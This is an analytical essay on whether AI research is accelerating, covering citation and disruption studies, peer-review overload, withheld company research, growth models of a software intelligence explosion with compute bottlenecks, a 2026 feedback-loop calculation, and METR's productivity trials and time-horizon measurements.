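In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied the effects of publication growth using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 241 subjects. When a subject published more papers in a year, citations became more concentrated on already famous papers, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely ever to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, and that when new ideas arrive too fast, competition for attention prevents any of them from building a following.

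AI shows some of the same concentration. Krenn and colleagues built a network of 64,719 concepts from AI papers and linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. Over time, a smaller share of the concepts accounted for a larger share of the links, perhaps because deep learning came to dominate the field or because authors' terminology became more uniform. Computer programs could also predict well which concepts researchers would newly combine. Given one pair that researchers later studied together and one pair that they did not, the best program ranked the first pair higher up to 93% of the time. Many of the pairs would make no sense as a research topic, which makes the ranking easier and the result weaker evidence that AI research is predictable.

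Yet AI replaced its dominant methods while the field was growing very fast. Deep learning displaced older methods in the 2010s, and the Transformer displaced the LSTM within a few years. Benchmarks probably helped, because a method that clearly beats the best previous score gets attention even if its authors are unknown. Chu and Evans' result may therefore apply less to AI methods that anyone can easily test than to those whose value is hard to demonstrate.

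In another well-known study, *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk examined whether new papers still change the direction of research. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cites them. Each later paper counts +1 if it cites the scored paper but none of that paper's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The score is the average of these values. For example, if six later papers fall into the first group, two into the second and two into the third, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score means that people stopped citing the older work. Average scores fell steeply between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This suggests that the enormous growth in the number of papers brought hardly any more breakthroughs.

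Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that the decline comes mostly from faulty records. A paper with no references listed in the database automatically gets the top score of 1, because no later work can be recorded as citing its references. Missing references are more common for older papers, which makes past research look more disruptive. When Holst and colleagues removed papers with no listed references, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that the decline persists in analyses that account for missing references. While the dispute lasts, the falling average is weak evidence about science in general. It is even weaker evidence about AI, because the series for papers ends before deep learning took off.

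### Overloaded reviewers

Peer review could help readers choose what to read, but at AI conferences it is under strain. Pangram, the company behind the AI-text detector, analysed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, or nearly four per submission. At that rate, the rise from 11,600 submissions the year before to 19,809 required about 30,000 more reviews. Many of the additional papers had no author qualified to review. According to a *Nature* news report from November 2025, Pangram classed 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. The detector may have misjudged some, and some reviewers may have read the paper carefully and used a chatbot only to write the review. But a fifth is a large share, and reviewers who are short of time have an obvious reason to have the chatbot do the reading too.

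Reviewing was inconsistent even before the surge. In 2021, when NeurIPS received less than half as many submissions as in 2025, its organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 38%, so the decisions were more consistent than chance. The closer decisions are to random, the more sense it makes for authors to resubmit a rejected paper unchanged. If a conference accepted 27% of papers at random, an author who kept resubmitting a paper would need 3.7 attempts on average to get it accepted, and each attempt would need new reviews.

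Most AI papers are public before review, so overloaded reviewers rarely keep a good method from spreading. But the overload makes acceptance a less reliable sign of quality, so readers rely more on an author's reputation or employer. Good ideas from unknown groups are then harder to notice, even though publishing more papers was expected to produce more of them.

### Research that companies do not publish

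Some of the most important research never becomes a paper. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter internal vetting and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Under such an embargo, the Chinchilla paper might have appeared in September 2022 instead of March. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that insights into training methods increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons, but gives no figures.

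Counting a company's papers would not show how much research it withholds. Suppose a company publishes 500 papers a year both before and after a stricter policy, but replaces its papers on training methods with papers on medicine and robotics. Its publication rate stays the same, but other developers lose research they could have used. A falling rate would also be ambiguous, since the company might have moved researchers to product development. Outsiders would need a list of the company's internal results to know what share it withholds.

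Differences between companies' models offer some indirect evidence. If every developer relied on the same public methods, models trained with the same computing power in the same period should perform about equally well. Mertens and colleagues found that the developer's identity accounts for about 14% of the differences in performance across all 809 models they studied. DeepSeek used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Secret methods are only one possible reason. Microsoft's models are mostly small ones trained partly on text that larger models wrote, and the calculation ignores the computing power used to generate that text. Efficiency also varied greatly among models from the same company, which secret methods shared within the company cannot explain.

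Computing power accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance, far more than either shared or private methods. But the data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities later improved for about a year without much growth in training computing power, so methods and data, public or private, may have become more important.

Secrecy doesn't seem to protect a lead for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with a paper on its training. R1 scored 139.7 on the Capabilities Index, above OpenAI's September models and three points below the o1 model of December 2024. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by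 an average of four months. That is shorter than the DeepMind embargo, so rivals may often rediscover a method, or learn from a competing model's outputs, before any paper appears. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that withheld methods could slow smaller developers considerably, although they would still gain from whatever the field continues to share.

Paper counts are therefore least informative about the companies with the most capable systems. The method that OpenAI developed for o1 adds nothing to the total. Even when such a company does publish, its paper counts the same as any other, so DeepSeek's paper on R1 adds no more than a routine application study.

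## When faster research would keep accelerating: the growth models

Long before AI could help with research, economists were modelling how new ideas become harder to find. Their models show how much research effort better AI must add for progress to accelerate by itself.

### The research equation

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it becomes

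*g* = θ · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β).

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model can reach the same performance with half the computing power. *g* is the yearly growth rate of *A*, *E* is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how well additional effort works in parallel. At λ = 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%, because research groups duplicate some of each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. At β = 1, the same effort yields half the growth rate after efficiency doubles. At β = 0, ideas stay equally easy to find, and if β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier.

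If β is positive, a team of constant size makes slower and slower proportional progress, and steady growth requires ever more effort. With λ and β both at 1, a field has to triple its effort every year to keep tripling its efficiency every year.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of this in a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort had risen substantially, while research productivity had fallen sharply. The best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

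Falling research productivity does not rule out runaway AI progress, although this finding is often taken as an argument against it. Over forty years at Moore's Law's pace, chip density doubles 20 times. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, so density doubled nearly five times for each doubling of researchers. Denser chips did not add researchers to the teams designing them, so chip research did not accelerate by itself. AI could be different if better systems do the research themselves.

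### When AI supplies the effort

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, consider an AI system that can do every task in AI software research. They hold the number of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could sustain an acceleration. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of the system, so effort grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* in the equation, and absorbing the constant of proportionality into θ, gives

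*g* = θ · *A*^λ · *A*^(−β) = θ · *A*^(λ − β).

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. That description is exact when λ is 1 and also holds when effort grows at a steady exponential rate.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With β = 1 and *r* = 1.2, that factor is 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With *r* = 0.7, it is 2^0.3, or 1.23, and each takes 23% more. If the first doubling takes a year, these small differences add up:

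| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten together | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

The pace depends on β as well as *r*. Setting β to 1 simplifies the arithmetic, but *r* = 1.2 then requires λ = 1.2, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Eth and Davidson instead assume no loss from working in parallel, so λ is 1 and β is 1/*r*. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last at *r* = 0.7, 11% less time at *r* = 1.2, and 37% less at *r* = 3.

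If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings in the table would shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years, which is physically impossible. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must fall to zero as software approaches the limits of what fixed hardware can do. A value above 1 therefore implies a temporary acceleration, and its length depends on how far away those limits are. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limits to lie just above human ability.

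The assumption that doubling efficiency doubles effort also needs checking. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run one. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model half the size needs half as much training text, so it takes a quarter as much computing power to train but half as much to run. If all progress came from shrinking models in this way, a fourfold gain in training efficiency would only double the number of copies. Effort would grow with the square root of *A*, and *r* would have to exceed 2. Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at similar rates, because some methods reduce only the computing power needed to run a model.

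A developer can also use better training methods to build a more capable model instead of running more copies of the old one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. Greater efficiency increases the research AI does per unit of computing power, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so a million extra copies help little if they all have to wait for a human to choose the next experiment. Doubling the number of copies will therefore add less than the simple equation predicts until AI can do the whole job.

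In all these cases, progress accelerates when *r* × *k* exceeds 1, where *k* is the percentage increase in research effort caused by a 1% rise in efficiency. In the simple equation, *k* is 1.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the effect of rising effort must exactly offset the effect of rising difficulty. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, which gives

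*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of effort.

Bloom and colleagues used this ratio, which makes *r* measurable even though AI does not yet do all of the research. People did most of the historical research, but the model assumes that AI effort would have the same effect.

Studies of other fields give little guidance on whether *r* is above 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects earlier estimates, many of them from patents or comparisons between countries. The exponent on research effort, which corresponds to λ, ranges from 0.10 to 0.85. The estimates of how existing ideas affect new ones imply values of β from −0.44 to 0.98. *r* can be far below 1 or far above it, depending on which values one combines, and with a negative β research would accelerate even without AI.

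*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which suggests a small positive β. The other found that returns to additional research effort diminish fairly strongly, so λ is well below 1. Because *r* is λ divided by β and both are small, modest errors in either can move it across the threshold. If λ is 0.3, for example, *r* is 1.5 when β is 0.2 but 0.75 when β is 0.4.

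For evidence closer to AI, Eth and Davidson use an estimate that the efficiency of computer algorithms in general improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets. They compare this with workforce growth of about 7% a year, based on the number of US programmers and computer science degrees between 1970 and 2014. That gives an *r* of about 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

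| What improved | Estimate of *r* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | about 7 | Eth and Davidson, citing earlier work by Davidson |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 | Eth and Davidson, citing earlier work by Davidson |
| Computer algorithms in general | about 4 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software, with computing power growing | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| AI software, with computing power fixed | 0.5–2 | Eth and Davidson |
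| AI software at leading companies | about 1 | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |

The two ranges for AI software depend heavily on judgement. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate by up to a factor of two to account for improvements that multiply each other, such as better training combined with faster ways to run a model. They suggest that new capabilities, which efficiency measures miss, could justify another doubling. They then lower the range because past researchers gained computing power every year, and an AI working on fixed hardware would not. Each adjustment is reasonable, but no data determine its size, and the final range includes both acceleration and slowdown.

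Ho and Whitfill (2025) reach a similar position in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the uncertainty ranges extend below it. Ho and Whitfill consider the available measures of effort and progress very imperfect, so they call for experiments.

### Papers and authors as measures of effort

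Research effort is hard to observe, so analysts often use a proxy. The studies that Erdil and colleagues review measure effort by spending or the number of full-time researchers, and often measure output by patents. Eth and Davidson illustrate *r* with a toy model that counts papers. They also include the growth in scientific publications in their evidence that research effort has risen exponentially, and use conference attendance to gauge how many AI researchers there are. Counting the people who write AI papers would be another way to measure the workforce.

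An inflated paper count makes *r* too low if papers are used to measure research effort, and too high if they are used to measure research output. Suppose efficiency triples every year and real effort grows by 30%. The formula uses logarithmic growth rates, so *r* is ln 3 / ln 1.3, or 4.2. If AI writing tools push growth in papers to 50%, an analyst who used papers to measure effort would get ln 3 / ln 1.5, or 2.7, and would underestimate the chance of acceleration.

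Measuring output by the number of papers causes the opposite error, an overestimate of *r*. Suppose useful research grows by 30% a year and the number of researchers by 20%, so *r* is 1.4. If the number of papers grows by 50%, the estimate rises to 2.2 even though research is no more productive.

Counting authors avoids some of this inflation, but longer author lists and newcomers with little training can still make effort seem to grow faster than it does. Author counts also leave out work by AI systems and by company researchers who do not publish. If that uncounted effort is growing faster than the number of authors, the estimate of *r* will be too high.

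The choice of which researchers to count can matter more than either kind of inflation. If efficiency triples every year, a 30% growth rate for the whole field gives an *r* of 4.2. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and a tripling would lower *r* to 1. Neither count is clearly right, because the whole field includes many people whose work has no effect on the best models, while the leading companies benefit from public research that their own staff did not do.

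### The compute bottleneck

Researchers test ideas by training models, so effort depends on computing power as well as labour. A common way to combine them is

*E* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *L* is research labour, human or AI. The two ½s give them equal weight. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits progress.

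At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to *E* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*). If *K* and *L* both start at 1, effective effort is also 1. If AI labour then grows without limit while *K* stays fixed, 1/*L* shrinks to zero and *E* approaches 2, so adding AI labour alone can at most double effective effort.

| Research labour, with computing power fixed | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
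|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

The limit of 2 is specific to σ = 0.5. With the same equal weights, labour can multiply effort by at most 5 at σ = 0.7, 16 at σ = 0.8 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Complementarity rules out an endless software-only acceleration if β is positive, but it allows a large temporary one when σ is close to 1. Even then, effort grows much more slowly than labour. At σ = 0.9, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies effort by about 7.5.

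Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for acceleration on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition is still *r* > 1. If σ equals 1, *r* times labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must exceed 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this form for technology as a whole and give thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of US research spending. With that weight, *r* would have to exceed about 1.4. If σ is below 1, effort eventually stops rising, and growth can explode only if β is negative. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since a fixed human staff would then produce an explosion too.

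The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies that respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per researcher can probably substitute one for the other easily, while companies that keep the ratio about the same probably need both. The estimated σ was 2.58, well above the threshold.

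Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of the best models. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run near full scale. Chips became cheaper, but full-scale training runs grew so much that the cost of a near-full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional labour adds nothing without more experiments.

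Neither result is secure. The first uses somewhat better data, but if total computing power were the right measure, accounting for model size should not have changed the estimate so much. The second depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, for which Whitfill and Wu had almost no data. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate from Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same proportion every year, σ would not change, but if the true ratio changed over time, this could distort both estimates.

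The same paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Such a survey would be cheap but might not settle the question. In the table, doubling labour raises effort by 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 46% at σ = 2, a difference that managers could hardly judge by intuition. The two cases differ clearly only when labour increases at least tenfold, which no company has tried with computing power fixed. Companies could get closer to an answer by giving randomly chosen teams very different amounts of AI labour.

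### The case for acceleration and the objections

Eth and Davidson argue that full automation would bring a large jump in research effort even before any feedback, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. They estimate that the chips used to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. That number rises as models grow. Under the Chinchilla rule, training with 100 times as much computing power calls for a model only 10 times as large, so the chips that trained it can run 10 times as many copies. They expect the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and guess that software efficiency could then double every month or two, compared with about every six months by their estimate at the time of writing.

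The first systems might be much less productive than these numbers suggest, because they may need a lot of computing power for each task. If an AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson think this would only delay the jump, since the systems would soon become more efficient and need less computing power. Progress after the jump depends on *r*. Even if *r* is below 1, they expect AI could keep improving at about its recent overall rate for a year or so before progress tapered off.

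The compute bottleneck is the most serious objection, and they offer several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and analyse each result more thoroughly. They could also work on methods that need little training, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. Small experiments may sometimes be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

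The first of these replies has a weakness. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but they also let the developer train a more powerful model on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that these effects cancel, leaving the number of experiments near the new frontier unchanged. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. GPT-4 shows that researchers can predict how a known method behaves at scale. Finding a new method that works only at scale is harder, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that such methods account for most past gains.

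The same results also make it uncertain whether past estimates of *r* would hold if computing power stopped growing. Past researchers moved to larger computing budgets every year, and each increase may have opened up easy discoveries that would not have helped at smaller scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of *A* and computing power. With computing power at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until the developer buys more chips. In that case, historical data would show high returns to research, but those returns would vanish as soon as hardware stopped growing. Searching for methods suited to fixed hardware might still help, but nobody has measured how much.

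Training time could also slow the loop. If each generation of AI takes months to train, progress has to wait, no matter how many researchers there are. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain for a better model. Training time is therefore more likely to delay progress than to limit it permanently, although each generation then improves by less than it could have.

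AI may also be good at only part of the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. In one test, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human labour kept producing gains for longer. If that holds for AI research in general, more copies of the same agent would soon add little, and further progress would need more capable models.

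If AI is better at improving some parts of training than others, progress can accelerate briefly in a way that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose training has two stages that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. The first tenfold improvement in that stage reduces the total cost by 45%. All later improvements to it can save at most another 5% of the original cost. Efficiency would rise quickly and then stall near twice its starting level, unless AI learned to improve the other stage as well. An early acceleration is therefore weak evidence of how long it will last.

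Holding hardware fixed, however, leaves out a source of acceleration. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This feedback could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak to, and it would ease the compute bottleneck. But it works more slowly than the software loop, and it depends on data centres that people may not want near them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

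### A calculation for 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, tries to measure whether existing feedback is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This requires

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

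The first term is *r*, and the product of the other two is *k*, the percentage by which effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Splitting *k* in two makes it possible to use the Epoch Capabilities Index for the step between efficiency and effort.

To estimate *r*, they assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They estimate that research effort also triples every year, because staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Dividing the two growth rates, ln 3 by ln 3, gives an *r* of 1.

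The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency comes from the relationship between training computing power and index scores. It assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

If *r* is 1, growth keeps its pace only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. The 4.5 additional points must therefore double effort, which takes an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

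Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises effort by a little under 50%, about half the increase needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

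The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only labour, which is one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third and computing power makes up the rest, a fourfold gain in labour raises effort by 59%, or only 3% per point. One-third is roughly labour's share of the cost of developing a model in one estimate they cite. The calculation also takes the uplift from a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the index gain from a different model.

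The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's author guessed, *r* rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, but the 3% estimate would not. Faster growth in effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not know how much the company spent on it. The data they say they most need are such spending shares, the companies' own rates of algorithmic progress, and direct measures of how much AI contributes.

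An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the latest gains would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each additional point is probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

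## Experiments on whether AI speeds up research work

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who adopt it and those who don't, which publication records cannot do. In a trial, chance decides who uses the tool, or which tasks they use it on, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from the tool.

Most trials so far have tested programming, which is a large part of AI research but not all of it. In May 2025, MIT disowned a widely cited 2024 preprint on materials science by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, saying it had no confidence in the data. The preprint had reported that researchers using AI discovered 44% more new materials.

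A trial also needs a good measure of output. As Becker, Rush and colleagues note in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), several workplace studies counted lines of code or the number of changes programmers submitted, and found gains of 14–51%. These counts have the same weakness as paper counts. AI-written code can be longer without doing more, and a programmer can split one change into two. A safer measure is the time people need to finish a task that they defined before the coin toss:

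change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

If AI cuts a task from 100 minutes to 80, the change is −20% and the uplift is 100/80, or 1.25.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that measured how long 96 software engineers at Google took to finish a complex task. Engineers who had three AI features finished about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. The experimenters set the task, so the result is weak evidence about how AI affects people working on code they already know well.

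### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR tested that case between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years.

The programmers listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the average task took two hours. Because every programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill had little effect on the comparison. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor,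 a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a speedup close to the forecasts is very unlikely for these programmers and tasks. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

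Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the times they later recorded, but they misjudged how much AI contributed, even after weeks of using it. Any figure based on people's own sense of how much AI speeds them up therefore needs caution, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

To see how the programmers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where the AI could add less to what they knew and lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project.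 Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive, because 246 tasks are too few to test each one separately.

The trial's result also depends heavily on the choice of measure, since counting lines of code would have shown a sizable gain from the same work. When AI was allowed, the programmers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more code per hour worked.

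Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. They think AI could substantially speed up work on small new projects or in code the programmer doesn't know. Much research code is like this, written for one experiment and then abandoned, so the trial may be a harder test for AI than everyday research programming.

### When programmers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. According to METR (2026), ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Those are uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero effect.

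METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had grown unwilling to give up AI. Some declined to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

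For example, suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The overall saving is 20%. If the programmer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving is 5%, which is correct for the eight tasks assigned by coin toss but not for the programmer's work as a whole.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Time also became harder to measure, because programmers could work on something else while an agent (an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself) was running. METR believes AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

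Refusing to work without a tool is some evidence that people value it. But the participants in the first trial also thought AI was saving them time, and some said work took less effort with it. People may want to keep a tool that makes work more pleasant even if it doesn't make them faster.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials with fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or none. This would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but could make them even less willing to take part.

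### How long a task an agent can finish alone

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, tests models working without human help. To calculate it, METR first records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours.

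METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is the latest value in the range that METR's tasks can measure well. The May 2026 edition of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

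Time horizons have grown much faster than the measured uplift. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. METR's later correction to its method lowered recent values by up to 20%, but the horizon still grew more than fourfold. Over roughly the same period, the uplift in METR's trials rose from 0.84 to 1.22 for the returning programmers, an increase of less than half. The 1.22 figure is probably too low, but the gain on withheld tasks would have to be very large for uplift to have grown as fast as time horizons.

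One reason for the difference is that people have to check an agent's work. Suppose a task takes a researcher *T* hours and an agent succeeds with probability *p*. The researcher spends *c* hours instructing the agent and checking the result, and does the task alone if the agent has failed. On average this takes

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours,

so using the agent saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*. For a 12-hour task with a 50% chance of success, two hours of checking gives an average of eight hours and an uplift of 1.5. Seven hours of checking gives an average of 13 hours, which is slower than working alone. Even if checking took no time at all, the uplift on tasks at the horizon could not exceed 2, because the researcher would still do half of them by hand.

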